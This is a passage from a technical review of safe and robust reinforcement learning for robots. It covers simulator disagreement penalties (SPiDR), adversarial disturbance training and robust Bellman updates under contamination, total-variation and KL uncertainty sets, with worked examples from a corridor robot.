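In their main theorem, As and colleagues add an ideal penalty to the cost, based on L and the largest W over all the simulated environments. A policy that stays within budget under this penalized cost also stays within budget in reality. The theorem assumes that a finite L exists for every policy and environment considered, that W is finite, and that at least one policy can meet the penalized constraint. If no policy can, the engineer has to improve the simulator or learn safely on the real system.

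A second theorem connects the ideal penalty to the disagreement that SPiDR measures. With high probability,

largest W ≤ C₁ × v + C₂ × ε + terms that shrink as n grows

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The number ε limits how far the real transition model, and each simulated one, may be from the average of the simulated models. The measure of distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real system can reach a next state that the simulators together rule out. The theorem also assumes that the state space is bounded and that the predicted next states always differ by some minimum amount.

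Adding more simulated environments does not shrink the ε term. If every simulator omits the drop in battery voltage, they may all predict nearly the same wrong next state, and v will be small where the penalty should be large. A large enough λ can still cover the error, but the engineer needs ε to choose that λ and cannot learn it from the simulators. The theorem therefore requires the engineer to know the overall quality of the simulator instead of the range of each parameter.

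### Tests of SPiDR in simulation and on two robots

As and colleagues first tested the method on six simulated tasks, training on each with five random seeds. In five of the tasks, the test environments changed parameters that had stayed fixed during training. For instance, a walking figure trained with varying motor strength but a constant torso length, then had to walk with longer and shorter torsos. The sixth task was driving a small race car past obstacles. Training used simple equations of motion, while the test used a more realistic model with tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour.

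SPiDR kept the cost within budget on all six tasks, which ordinary domain randomization and training in a single environment both failed to do. On the race car, only SPiDR stayed within budget; RAMU, the single-environment method of Queeney and Benosman, did not. On the walking and balancing tasks, the two performed about equally well.

A policy trained with domain randomization still broke the constraint in the race car test after the researchers widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. In three tasks where they varied the number of simulators, n, from 1 to 128, SPiDR satisfied the constraint from n = 8 upwards, and training took only slightly longer for n up to 32.

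The physical tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its area, and harder collisions incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint went beyond 75% of its limit, since excessive joint motion can make the legs collide. All training took place in simulation, and each policy then had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

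SPiDR met the constraint on both robots, while domain randomization met it in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on the hardware. On the car, SPiDR also performed the task better, because the policy trained with domain randomization drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward in moving from simulation to the robot. Repeating the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm gave the same result for safety.

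The researchers also tried a simpler remedy on the car, training with a smaller budget. Even with a training budget of zero, the policy broke the real constraint, because the algorithm could not find a policy that met that budget. A smaller budget also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, while SPiDR makes it more cautious where the simulators' predictions differ more.

With its default settings, RAMU followed the commands on the Go1 in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all its trials. SPiDR had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on many environments, while RAMU trained on only one. As and colleagues suggest that a single environment may not be enough for this robot, and that combining the two methods could work better.

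The way λ is chosen weakens the claim that SPiDR needs no contact with the real system. For the robot experiments, the researchers first used the simulator to find a value at which the penalty was about as large as the ordinary cost. They then started on the real robot with the largest λ in their range and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the budget. The first run is safe only if that largest value is large enough, which they say an engineer can judge from knowledge of the simulator's accuracy. Later runs recover performance, but they also take place on the real robot, where lowering λ too far would break the constraint.

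### Building the simulator from real data

An engineer without an accurate simulator might make one by calibrating the parameters of a physics simulator with records from the real machine. After each run on the target system, Rajeswaran and colleagues use Bayes' rule to give more probability to the parameter values under which the recorded transitions were likely. They then train a new policy on the updated range of environments and collect another run.

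In their test, the hopper's mass and ground friction were far from the values initially assumed likely in the simulator. Five runs on the target were enough to find a policy that hopped without falling, and 11 to find a good one. Learning from the target alone would have taken more than 20,000 runs. But the target was also a simulated hopper, and some setting of the two parameters matched it exactly, which may not be true of a real machine. The early runs also used policies trained on the wrong environments and presumably included falls, which the owner of a physical robot might not accept.

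The alternative is to learn the whole simulator from data, usually by training it to predict the next state. Policy training can exploit the errors of a learned simulator just as it can exploit those of a flow solver. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, explain that good average predictions don't prevent this, because a simulator may be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that the policy learns to repeat. Nor is it enough for the simulator to match only the value of the best policy, because it could still be wrong about every other policy.

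They propose instead to make the simulator accurate about the value of every policy that might be used. In their formulation, one player looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. In a controlled two-dimensional test, this method reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered. Policies trained only in the resulting simulator performed almost as well as possible in the true environment.

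The data requirement is harder to meet on a machine that must not be damaged. The records have to cover the states that future policies will visit, including policies that exploit the simulator's errors. Dann and colleagues therefore actively choose new data where the simulator is most likely to be misleading. On a physical system, this could mean running the policies whose safety is most in doubt.

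Records from the old corridor floor may be enough to calibrate the friction in a physics simulator, and the engineer can then lower it to simulate a polished floor. A neural network trained on the same records has no friction setting, so it would also need records from polished floors.

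## Adding deliberate disturbances during training

Engineers who cannot change the physics of an environment can still disturb the learner, for example by pushing a robot while it walks, overriding some of its commands or feeding it false sensor readings. In adversarial training, a second program, called the adversary, chooses the disturbances and learns which ones do the most harm, while the learner practises coping with them.

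The two programs play a game. If ν is the adversary's policy and R(π, ν) is the expected total reward when both act, the learner tries to solve

maximize the lowest R(π, ν) over all ν the adversary may use

In a problem with a safety budget, the adversary may instead try to raise the total cost.

If we hold the adversary's policy ν fixed, the learner in effect faces a new transition model, because going fast in the corridor leads to the edge more often when the adversary also pushes the robot sideways. The adversary's possible policies therefore serve as an uncertainty set, and the engineer needs only one environment.

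### Forces on the body

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated errors in a model as extra forces. Higher friction in deployment, for example, resembles a force at the points of contact that opposes the motion. They thought it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ, so they let an adversary push on chosen points of a simulated body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper.

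Training alternates between the two programs. The learner first improves against a fixed adversary. Then the learner stays fixed while the adversary improves, with a reward that is the negative of the learner's. If the adversary never changed, the learner could adapt to just one pattern of pushes.

In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push a leaning pole further over when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more and risked leaving its track. A backward push would have done less harm, since the cart could have slowed down.

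Pinto and colleagues trained policies at one mass and one friction value, then tested them at others. On the hopper and a running figure, these policies earned much more reward than ordinary ones for most combinations of mass and friction. All the tests were in simulation. The engineer does not have to specify the deployment friction, but does have to decide where the disturbing forces act and how large they may be.

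### Replaced actions

An adversary that takes over a physical robot's own motors can disturb it without the extra equipment an engineer would need to push on its foot. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the learner choose an action at every step, but with probability α the robot carries out the adversary's action instead. They compare this to an abrupt disturbance, such as someone pushing the robot. In a second version, the robot always carries out a blend, (1 − α) times the learner's action plus α times the adversary's, which is more like a constant force from a heavier body. One neural network chooses the learner's actions and another the adversary's, and both train on a critic that estimates the value of the combined behaviour.

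When the learner picks a and the adversary picks b, replacement gives the next state the distribution

(1 − α) × p(· | s, a) + α × p(· | s, b)

Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy in this game is also the best policy against a rectangular uncertainty set containing all the mixtures the adversary can produce. Each mixture is within α of the nominal model in total variation distance. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also notes the close relation to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance.

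Suppose the corridor robot can steer straight at the wall, which always takes it to the edge. With α = 0.05, going fast leads to the edge with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, and the expected cost is 1.45. To cover the polished floor, where the probability is 0.2, α has to be at least 1/9, or about 0.11.

The set contains only changes that the robot's own actions can reproduce. If the worst available action reached the edge only half the time, α = 1/9 would raise the probability to just 0.14. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle every kind of worst case. But the engineer supplies a single number instead of a set of models.

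### Corrupted observations

An adversary can also falsify the policy's observations instead of disturbing the motors. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies this for problems with a safety budget. The true state remains s, but the policy acts on a reading within a distance ε of s. The false reading represents sensor noise or a perception error.

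For this adversary, the researchers train critics for reward and cost, then search the allowed readings for the one that would lead the policy to the action with the highest estimated future cost. The adversary has no policy network of its own. A second attack looks for the highest future reward, which is just as dangerous because any policy that earns more reward than the best policy within the cost budget must exceed that budget.

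In one simulated task, a car had to drive fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. An ordinary safe policy had an average cost of 0.16 without attacks and 184 under either attack. Training against the cost-raising attack reduced the cost under both attacks to 0.02 or less, while the reward without attacks fell by about 10%.

Liu and colleagues also bound the harm that one false reading can do:

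increase in expected future cost ≤ 2Kε × (q + γ/(1 − γ)) × c_max

K limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as the reading changes, q is the highest probability that any action leads directly to an unsafe state, and c_max is the highest cost of a single step. A policy that reacts smoothly to its readings and stays away from unsafe states is therefore harder to attack.

False readings can only make the robot act as its policy would in some nearby state. An adversary that controls the motors can cause a wider range of changes. There is no particular reason to expect the changes caused by false readings to resemble the effects of a polished floor.

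### The cost of carrying out the disturbances

All three adversaries can work in a single environment, but the disturbances really happen there, and on a physical machine they cause real collisions and falls.

Queeney and Benosman's adversary, which was trained to maximize cost, replaced the policy's action at 5% of steps. That is about 50 times per 1,000-step episode, with between 36 and 64 interventions in about 95% of episodes, and about 50,000 times over the 1 million steps of training. On a robot running at 15 steps per second, the rate Ankile and colleagues recorded on theirs, a hostile action would occur every 1.3 seconds on average.

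Each step in these tasks was scored 0 if safe and 1 if unsafe, and the safety budget for an episode was 100. If every intervention caused two unsafe steps, the adversary alone would use up the whole budget. Even if only one intervention in 10,000 broke something, training would cause five breakages on average, and the chance of none would be below 1%.

In the corridor, an adversary with α = 0.05 that steers at the wall adds an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, even if the learner always chooses a harmless action. At α = 1/9, the strength needed to cover the polished floor, the adversary adds 1.11. This exceeds the budget of 1.0 whatever the learner does, even though driving slowly on a real polished floor might be safe.

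A cost-maximizing adversary learns to cause exactly the failures that the constraint forbids, and it gets better at this as training goes on. Accidental disturbances would usually be milder. Replacing the adversary with random noise is safer but often gives little protection. In the car task, Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on randomly corrupted readings, and its cost under the cost-raising attack was still 184, the same as with no robust training.

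Pinto and colleagues describe learning in the real world as too expensive and dangerous even without an adversary. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that their method must attack the acting policy during data collection, which could make real-world training expensive.

A live adversary may still be acceptable where bad actions do little harm. Pinto and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against an adversary improved robot grasping, where the usual result of failure is presumably a dropped object.

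### Rarer or weaker disturbances

Intervening less often shrinks the uncertainty set in the same proportion. At a rate of 0.5%, an episode has five interventions instead of 50, and a million steps have 5,000. But in the corridor, α = 0.005 raises the edge probability only from 0.1 to 0.1045, far below the probability on the polished floor.

Experiments also give little support for very low rates. Tessler and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on the hopper and tested the policies with new body masses. Replacing actions worked best at 0.1 to 0.15, or 100 to 150 interventions per 1,000 steps. On pole balancing, however, α = 0.1 gave worse results than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the learner to solve the task.

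*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally. Disturbances compound over an episode, so strong ones can make the task unsolvable and leave nothing useful to learn from, while weak ones do not produce meaningful robustness. Liu and colleagues handle this by starting with small false readings and gradually increasing the allowed error. This helps the learner explore early on, but it still faces the strongest attacks later.

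Another option is to limit the adversary's total influence. *ACReL* (2021) gives the adversary a budget that corresponds to a level of conditional value at risk (CVaR). With a budget of 1, the agent optimizes the ordinary average. With a budget of 25, it optimizes the average over the worst 4% of outcomes, and with 100, the average over the worst 1%. In a test where an agent had to reach a goal near lava, the best path for the ordinary average ran right along the edge, while the best paths at the 4% and 1% levels kept further away. An engineer can use the budget to set how cautious the policy should be, but would still need a separate limit on what the adversary may do, because the budget does not ensure that a physical system survives each disturbance.

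### Keeping the adversary in simulation

Pinto and colleagues avoid physical damage by training entirely in a simulator. They point out that a simulated adversary can also have "super-powers", such as suddenly changing friction or mass, which would be hard to do with a real robot.

Adding disturbances requires less of the simulator than domain randomization does. To push on a simulated foot, the engineer needs a simulator that accepts outside forces, but does not need to vary its friction or know the range of friction values. A simulator with fixed physics may be enough, and the forces can partly mimic the effects of its errors.

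The simulator still has to be close enough to reality for a limited force to reproduce the difference. If the simulator omits a whole effect, such as a delay in the motors, there may be no allowed push that imitates it. Adding disturbances also does not solve the original problem for systems such as turbulent flows, for which engineers have no adequate simulator.

### Stronger adversaries for constrained problems

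Some recent work on safety constraints has made the adversary more capable. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that attacks a driving policy over several steps to make it fail. The adversary chooses an action for the car, and the method calculates a small change to the policy's input that would lead it to take that action. Such an adversary learns by carrying out attacks and observing the results, which could hardly be done with a car on a public road.

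In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), an antagonist perturbs the environment to lower the reward and violate the constraint. The learner fits a transition model and must find a policy that satisfies the constraint under the worst perturbation.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, consider false readings that build up over time. The allowed change from one step to the next grows with the size of earlier disturbances, so an attack can start gently and become severe. Their method trains a critic for the worst-case cost. In place of the action the policy would take in the next state, the critic's target uses the most costly action that any allowed false reading could produce:

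c(s, a) + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that a false reading could cause

(The loss function they print for training takes the lowest value instead, presumably by mistake.) This calculation needs no separate attacker, but the policy still acts under attack while it collects its training data. All of these attacks took place in simulated tasks with a ball or a car, and Xu and colleagues leave real-world systems to future work.

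On the task where the ball follows a circle, their policy had an average cost of 3.84 under the gradually growing attack, compared with 25.32 for the 2022 method of Liu and colleagues. The 2022 method had the lower cost on all four tasks under the simpler cost-raising attack, which it had trained against. Adversarial training protects best against the kind of attack used in training, so an engineer who trains with live attacks still has to choose the right kind.

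### Attacks computed on undisturbed data

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the live interventions were necessary by keeping the adversary in the training calculations but letting only the learner act. The policy kept nearly all of its advantage with blended actions but lost its improvement with replaced actions, so the replacement version needed both the calculations and the live interventions. This may be because a blended action differs only slightly from one the robot has tried, while a replaced action may be completely different, leaving the critic with no data to evaluate it.

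To handle false sensor readings, *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAFER, a method that never attacks the policy while it is acting. The current policy acts normally, and a replay buffer stores the transitions. Training then has two steps.

The first step works out what the policy should do in each recorded state. It gives each action a target probability proportional to

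π_old(a | s) × exp((Q_r(s, a) − λ × Q_c(s, a)) / η)

Here π_old is the current policy, and Q_r and Q_c are the critics for reward and cost. The weight λ keeps the expected cost within the budget, and η limits how far the target moves from the current policy.

In the second step, the policy network learns to match these target probabilities, first from the true reading and then from the worst false reading nearby. The false reading is only an input to the network during this calculation, and the robot never acts on it.

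The researchers compared SAFER with their 2022 method, which attacks the acting policy, and with CVPO, the non-robust algorithm that SAFER builds on. They also tried adding live attacks to CVPO. The table gives averages over runs without attacks and under the two attacks from 2022.

| Simulated task | Measure | CVPO, no robust training | CVPO with live attacks | 2022 method, live attacks | SAFER, no live attacks |
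|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a circle | Reward | 276 | 0.5 | 307 | 302 |
| | Cost | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Running drone | Reward | 363 | 272 | 276 | 208 |
| | Cost | 44.9 | 52.7 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Running ant | Reward | 695 | 322 | 650 | 522 |
| | Cost | 83.8 | 74.1 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

SAFER was about as safe as the 2022 method. It earned a similar reward with the car, but about 25% less with the drone and 20% less with the ant. It also reached a given reward with far fewer constraint violations during training. Under live attacks, CVPO either remained unsafe or, with the car, stopped doing the task. Training it on falsified copies of stored readings did not fix these problems, so SAFER's success depends on more than using undisturbed data.

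Its data collection is still risky because a half-trained policy has to act in the environment. Liu and colleagues tested it only on fairly simple simulated tasks, and they warn that the cost critic is hard to train when violations are rare and episodes are long.

SAFER shows that robustness to sensor errors does not require live attacks. A false reading does not change what an action does in the true state, so the recorded outcome is still correct. Changed physics is harder to handle because the recorded outcomes may no longer be accurate. If the floor has since been polished, the robot will slip more often than it did in the records. To protect against such a change without disturbing the machine, a method has to calculate the effects of less favourable outcomes, for example by altering the next state in a recorded transition.

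## Computing worst-case values from ordinary training data

The robust Bellman operator makes this calculation possible. It works like the ordinary Bellman update, except that it averages over the least favourable transition model in the uncertainty set instead of the nominal one. For a cost critic, the update is

Q(s, a) ← c(s, a) + γ × highest average of V(s′) over the models in U(s, a)

Here V(s′) is the expected future cost from the next state if the policy picks the action there, and U(s, a) contains the allowed distributions of the next state. A reward critic uses the lowest average instead.

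The set usually contains infinitely many models, but the data come from only one of them, the nominal model. For several common kinds of set, a formula expresses the worst-case average in terms of averages under the nominal model and a few extra quantities. A learner can estimate these nominal averages from ordinary training data.

### Formulas for three uncertainty sets

In the corridor, going fast leads to the edge with probability 0.1, and the edge has a future cost of 10. The ordinary target is 1.0, and the correct target on the polished floor is 2.0.

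A contamination set mixes the nominal distribution with an arbitrary one. The nominal distribution has weight 1 − R and the arbitrary one has weight R. In the worst case, the arbitrary part always leads to the costliest state, so the worst average is

(1 − R) × nominal average of V(s′) + R × highest V over all states

With R = 0.1, the corridor target is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

A total-variation set allows probability σ to move from any outcomes to any others. The worst case takes it from the cheapest outcomes and gives it to the costliest state. With σ = 0.1, the edge probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the target is 2.0. The general formula is

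lowest value, over η, of: nominal average of max(V(s′), η) + σ × (highest V over all states − η)

The threshold η separates the low-cost outcomes that lose their probability from those that keep it. In the corridor, the best η is 0, which gives 1.0 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.0.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) set limits the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the nominal probabilities. For the polished floor, this divergence is

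0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

so the set must have a radius δ of about 0.044 to include it. The worst average is

lowest value, over β > 0, of: β × ln(nominal average of exp(V(s′)/β)) + β × δ

The exponential gives high-cost outcomes extra weight, and β controls how much. In the corridor, the best β is about 12.3. This gives the centre a weight of 1 and the edge a weight of 2.25, with a nominal average of 1.125. The two terms are then 1.45 and 0.55, which add up to 2.0.

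Contamination gives a slightly lower target than total variation at the same size, because it takes probability from the edge as well as the centre before adding any back. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Wang and Zou (2021) correctly note that the contamination set lies inside the total-variation set of the same size. They conclude that the total-variation set is less conservative, but it is more conservative because the larger set has the lower worst-case value.

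The choice of set matters much more when the building also has a state with a very high future cost. Suppose there is a staircase with a future cost of 100, which a fast move in this corridor never reaches. At a set size of 0.1, the contamination target rises from 1.9 to 10.9 and the total-variation target from 2.0 to 11.0, because both sets allow a move straight to the staircase. The KL target stays at 2.0, because a KL set gives no probability to a next state that has none in the nominal environment. An engineer therefore has to choose between guarding against impossible jumps and having no protection against outcomes that never occur in the nominal environment.

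### What one recorded transition can estimate

Single recorded transitions are enough for ordinary training because the errors in their targets cancel out over many records, and the same is true with a contamination set. At R = 0.1, a record that ends at the centre gives a target of 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1, and one that ends at the edge gives 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 1.9.

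The KL formula behaves differently because it takes the logarithm of an average. With only one next state, there is nothing to average, so the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves V(s′) + βδ. This is lowest when β shrinks to zero. The target is then V(s′), or 1.0 on average, and is no longer robust. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma et al., 2023) shows that the same thing happens for a family of related sets.

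Fixing β at its best value of 12.3 still leaves the average target too low, at 1.55. Using several next states for the same state and action reduces the bias but does not remove it. With two next states per target, the average rises only to about 1.27 if the learner chooses β afresh each time. Even with ten, about 35% of the batches contain no slip to the edge, and their target is zero.

An earlier method that Liang and colleagues describe removes the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, a way of combining estimates from batches of different sizes. The program picks a random number N and draws 2^(N+1) next states from a simulator for the same state and action. It compares the estimate from the full batch with the average of the estimates from its two halves. The difference shows how the bias changes with batch size, and the program scales it so that the bias cancels out on average. This takes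 two draws when N is 0 and 32 when N is 4, with no upper limit. A physical robot would have to return to exactly the same position and speed before every draw.

Total variation is easier. Once the learner knows the right η for a state and action, the formula contains only a plain average, so single records are enough. At η = 0, the corridor records give targets of 1 and 11, which average 2.0 across the records. But η must be the same for all records of that state and action. If the learner chose the best η for each record separately, the average would be 1.9, the same as for contamination.

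| Uncertainty set | Size | Corridor target | What the learner needs besides single records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.1 | 1.9 | The highest future cost over all states |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 2.0 | The highest future cost over all states, and a threshold η for each state and action |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.044 | 2.0 | Several next states for each state and action, or an estimate of their distribution |

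### Robust learning from a single trajectory

Wang and Zou used contamination sets to build a robust version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with one value for each state and action. At every step, the program observes the next state and moves the table entry towards

c(s, a) + γ × (1 − R) × V(s′) + γ × R × highest V over all states

V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. The program finds the highest V by searching its own table, so it needs no extra data. It also needs no transition model. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10,000 entries, while a full transition model would have 10 million.

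The table provably converges to the correct robust values, and it needs only a constant factor more data than ordinary Q-learning. The amount of data required for this guarantee grows as the rarest state–action pair becomes rarer. On a carefully controlled machine, the rarest pairs probably include the dangerous ones, such as driving fast near the edge.

In two of their tests, Frozen Lake and Cart-Pole, the environment sometimes jumped to a random state during training but not afterwards. Robust Q-learning earned much more reward overall than ordinary Q-learning, and its advantage grew as the jumps became more frequent. In a third test, where a taxi carries passengers, it also did better than an adaptation of Pinto and colleagues' adversarial training. But that test sometimes moved the taxi to the state with the lowest estimated value, which is exactly the disturbance that a contamination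 set assumes. Researchers still build on this update, for example in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Liang and colleagues wanted to use less pessimistic sets without a simulator. Their family includes KL sets and also chi-squared sets, which measure the squared changes in probability relative to the nominal probabilities. The chi-squared case is the easiest to follow. Written for cost, its worst average is

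lowest value, over η, of: η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √(nominal average of max(V(s′) − η, 0)²)

where ρ is the size of the set. A size of about 0.056 just includes the polished floor, and the best η is then −8. A record that ends at the centre contributes 8² = 64 to the average under the root, and one that ends at the edge contributes 18² = 324. The nominal average is 90, which gives a target of 2.0. Taking the root separately for each record would give an average target of only 1.49.

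The algorithm therefore keeps a running average of the quantity under the root for each state and action, and takes the root only of that average. It updates the running averages fastest, η more slowly, and the table of values slowest, so the averages have settled by the time the values change noticeably. Liang and colleagues prove that all three converge to the correct robust solution, although the proof does not establish how many steps this takes.

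A test of the method used a small grid where a robot walks to a goal beside water while the wind sometimes pushes it in a random direction. In training, the wind struck with probability 0.5 at each step, and each run lasted 3 million steps. The robust policies took a longer route away from the water. Among the sizes tested, 1.0 worked best when the wind probability rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, and 1.5 worked best at 0.9. The robust policies also did better than the ordinary one when the wind probability stayed at 0.5.

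Wang and Zou's contamination method performed about the same as ordinary Q-learning in most of these tests, and sometimes worse, even with the best of several values of R. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the method being too cautious. This seems plausible because the wind pushes the robot only a short distance, while a contamination set includes the possibility that it lands in the worst square on the grid.

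### From tables to continuous states

A table of running averages, one for each pair of state and action, works only if the learner returns to the same pairs many times. A robot with continuous positions and speeds almost never does, so most practical methods replace the table with a neural network, which estimates values for states that resemble the recorded ones.

Replacing the table with a network weakens the theoretical guarantees. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many earlier methods have convergence guarantees only for a finite number of states. With a table, repeated robust updates converge because each one shrinks the largest error. A network cannot represent every possible set of values, so after each update the program has to pick the closest values the network can represent. This step can increase the largest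 error again, and the estimates may then grow without limit.

One known condition for avoiding this is that no model in the set gives any next state more than 1/γ times its nominal probability. At γ = 0.99, the edge probability in the corridor could rise only from 0.1 to about 0.101. The polished floor doubles the edge probability, so γ would have to be below 0.5, which gives an effective horizon of less than two steps. Li and colleagues avoid the condition by using an uncertainty set made up of mixtures of several transition models. Their method needs samples from each of these models, so an engineer with data from one floor could not use it.

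Wang and Zou also extended their method from tables to estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features of the state. The extension evaluates a given policy but doesn't improve it. It replaces the highest V with a smooth approximation that requires adding up a term for every state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many states.

Liang and colleagues also made a neural-network version of their algorithm, with one network for the values and another for η. It uses two update speeds instead of three, which they acknowledge may bias η and make the targets too low. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, its policies handled weaker motors and random actions about as well as those of other robust methods. The engineer still has to choose the size of the uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that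 keeping this size fixed throughout training can make deep robust methods unstable or overly cautious.

### Fitting a model and making it pessimistic

Another way to get several next states for one action is to learn a transition model from the nominal data and sample from it. The method is then no longer model-free, but it still doesn't need a simulator or any changes to the real environment.

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a fixed log. It starts with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains a randomized policy together with its critics, and adds a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates random samples resembling its training data. Given a recorded state and action, the autoencoder generates several possible next states. DR-SAC averages over these in the KL formula and uses the result as the critic's target. If the log contains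 enough fast runs in the corridor, about one in ten of the generated next states should be the edge.

The formula also needs the best β for every recorded state and action. With each β solved for separately, training took 260 minutes on a simple task, swinging up a pendulum with a motor. Cui and colleagues instead trained a network to predict β for all of them, which cut the time to 4.7 minutes with about the same robustness. Ordinary soft actor-critic took 1.7 minutes.

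DR-SAC was compared with several other algorithms on five simulated tasks. In the spacecraft task, DR-SAC averaged a reward of 240 when the engines were weakened by 20%, while every other method fell below 180. When they were weakened by 30%, its reward was 9.8 times that of ordinary soft actor-critic. The gains on the other tasks were smaller. On HalfCheetah, a running figure, DR-SAC's reward stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the back leg changed by up to 50%, while that of soft actor-critic fell below 5,950.

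The way the researchers chose the radius of the KL set makes it harder to say how well DR-SAC would work with one physical machine. They trained with several values and kept the one that performed best, which for the pendulum meant the one with the best overall robustness. The best radius ranged from 0.2 for HalfCheetah to 0.75 for pole balancing. An engineer with only nominal data could not measure robustness this way and would have to choose the radius by judgement.

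The logs were also unusually varied. Each contained a million transitions, and 30% or 50% of the actions were random, depending on the task. A careful controller running a working machine would take far fewer unusual actions, and collecting that many random actions on a physical robot could be as risky as training with an adversary.

Finally, the comparison with RFQI, the only other robust method, did not use uncertainty sets of equal size. RFQI uses total variation and DR-SAC uses KL, but Cui and colleagues gave both the same radius value. In the corridor, a radius of 0.75 would allow an edge probability of about 0.60 under KL, but 0.85 under total variation. RFQI may therefore have done worse partly because it had to guard against larger changes. It also took longer to train, at 238 minutes on the spacecraft task compared with 36 for DR-SAC.

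KL sets have another weakness in simulators without randomness. If an action always leads to the same next state, a KL set around that outcome contains no other outcome, however large its radius. Herremans and colleagues added a little random noise to the actions in their simulated tasks to avoid this. The physics in DR-SAC's pendulum task are deterministic, so any spread among the generated next states presumably comes from errors in the autoencoder. The protection would then depend on how well the autoencoder fits the data as well as on the radius.

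Herremans and colleagues also learn a transition model but collect their data live. A first network predicts the mean and spread of the next state and reward. A second network, the adversarial auxiliary model, takes this prediction, the state and the action, and outputs a shifted prediction. It is trained to make outcomes with a low expected return more likely while staying close to the first network's prediction, as measured by KL divergence. The learner then practises on short imaginary runs that begin in recorded states and follow the shifted predictions. The second network therefore disturbs only these imaginary runs, and the robot acts in the unaltered environment.

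A weight sets how much the second goal counts. A small weight leaves the two networks almost identical, and a larger one makes the second more pessimistic. An engineer cannot tell from the weight which environments the policy should withstand, because the weight isn't a radius. The values used were 0.3 for balancing a pendulum, 0.004 for a one-legged hopper and 0.001 for a walking figure, so they give little guidance for a new machine. The KL penalty also measures distance from the learned model, not the real environment, so errors in the first network carry over to the second.

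On the hopper, the shifts made physical sense. The pessimistic model predicted that the torso would rotate faster and the leg and thigh joints more slowly, both of which make the hopper harder to control. It also predicted slower forward motion, which reduces the reward.

The method used much less data than DR-SAC's million transitions. Training took 15,000 steps for the pendulum, 125,000 for the hopper and 230,000 for the walker. At 15 steps per second, this would be between 17 minutes and 4.3 hours of motion. Herremans and colleagues trained with only three random seeds, which makes the results less certain. DR-SAC and the auxiliary model protect only the reward, and neither includes a safety budget.

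### When cost has its own worst case

To add a safety budget, a learner can train a second robust critic for cost, using the same formulas. The worst-case model for cost may then differ from the one for reward, which causes problems for algorithms that maximize reward minus λ times cost and adjust λ to keep cost within the budget.

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 50 at a cost of 1 when the robot carries a heavy load, and a reward of 80 at a cost of 3 on a slippery floor. The cost budget is 2. With λ = 10, the combined score is 50 − 10 = 40 under the heavy load and 80 − 30 = 50 on the slippery floor. A learner that takes the worst case of the combined score therefore plans for the heavy load. Because the cost there is only 1, it would lower λ, even though the policy is over budget on the slippery floor. Separate critics for reward and cost avoid this mistake, since the cost critic uses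 the slippery floor whatever λ is.

Even with separate critics, adjusting λ may not find the best policy. In an ordinary constrained problem, an engineer could toss a fair coin before each episode to choose between a fast policy and a cautious one. The expected reward and cost would be halfway between those of the two policies, and a single policy without memory can always achieve the same result. The possible combinations of reward and cost therefore form a convex region, one without dents, so some value of λ leads to the best reward within the budget. This property is called strong duality.

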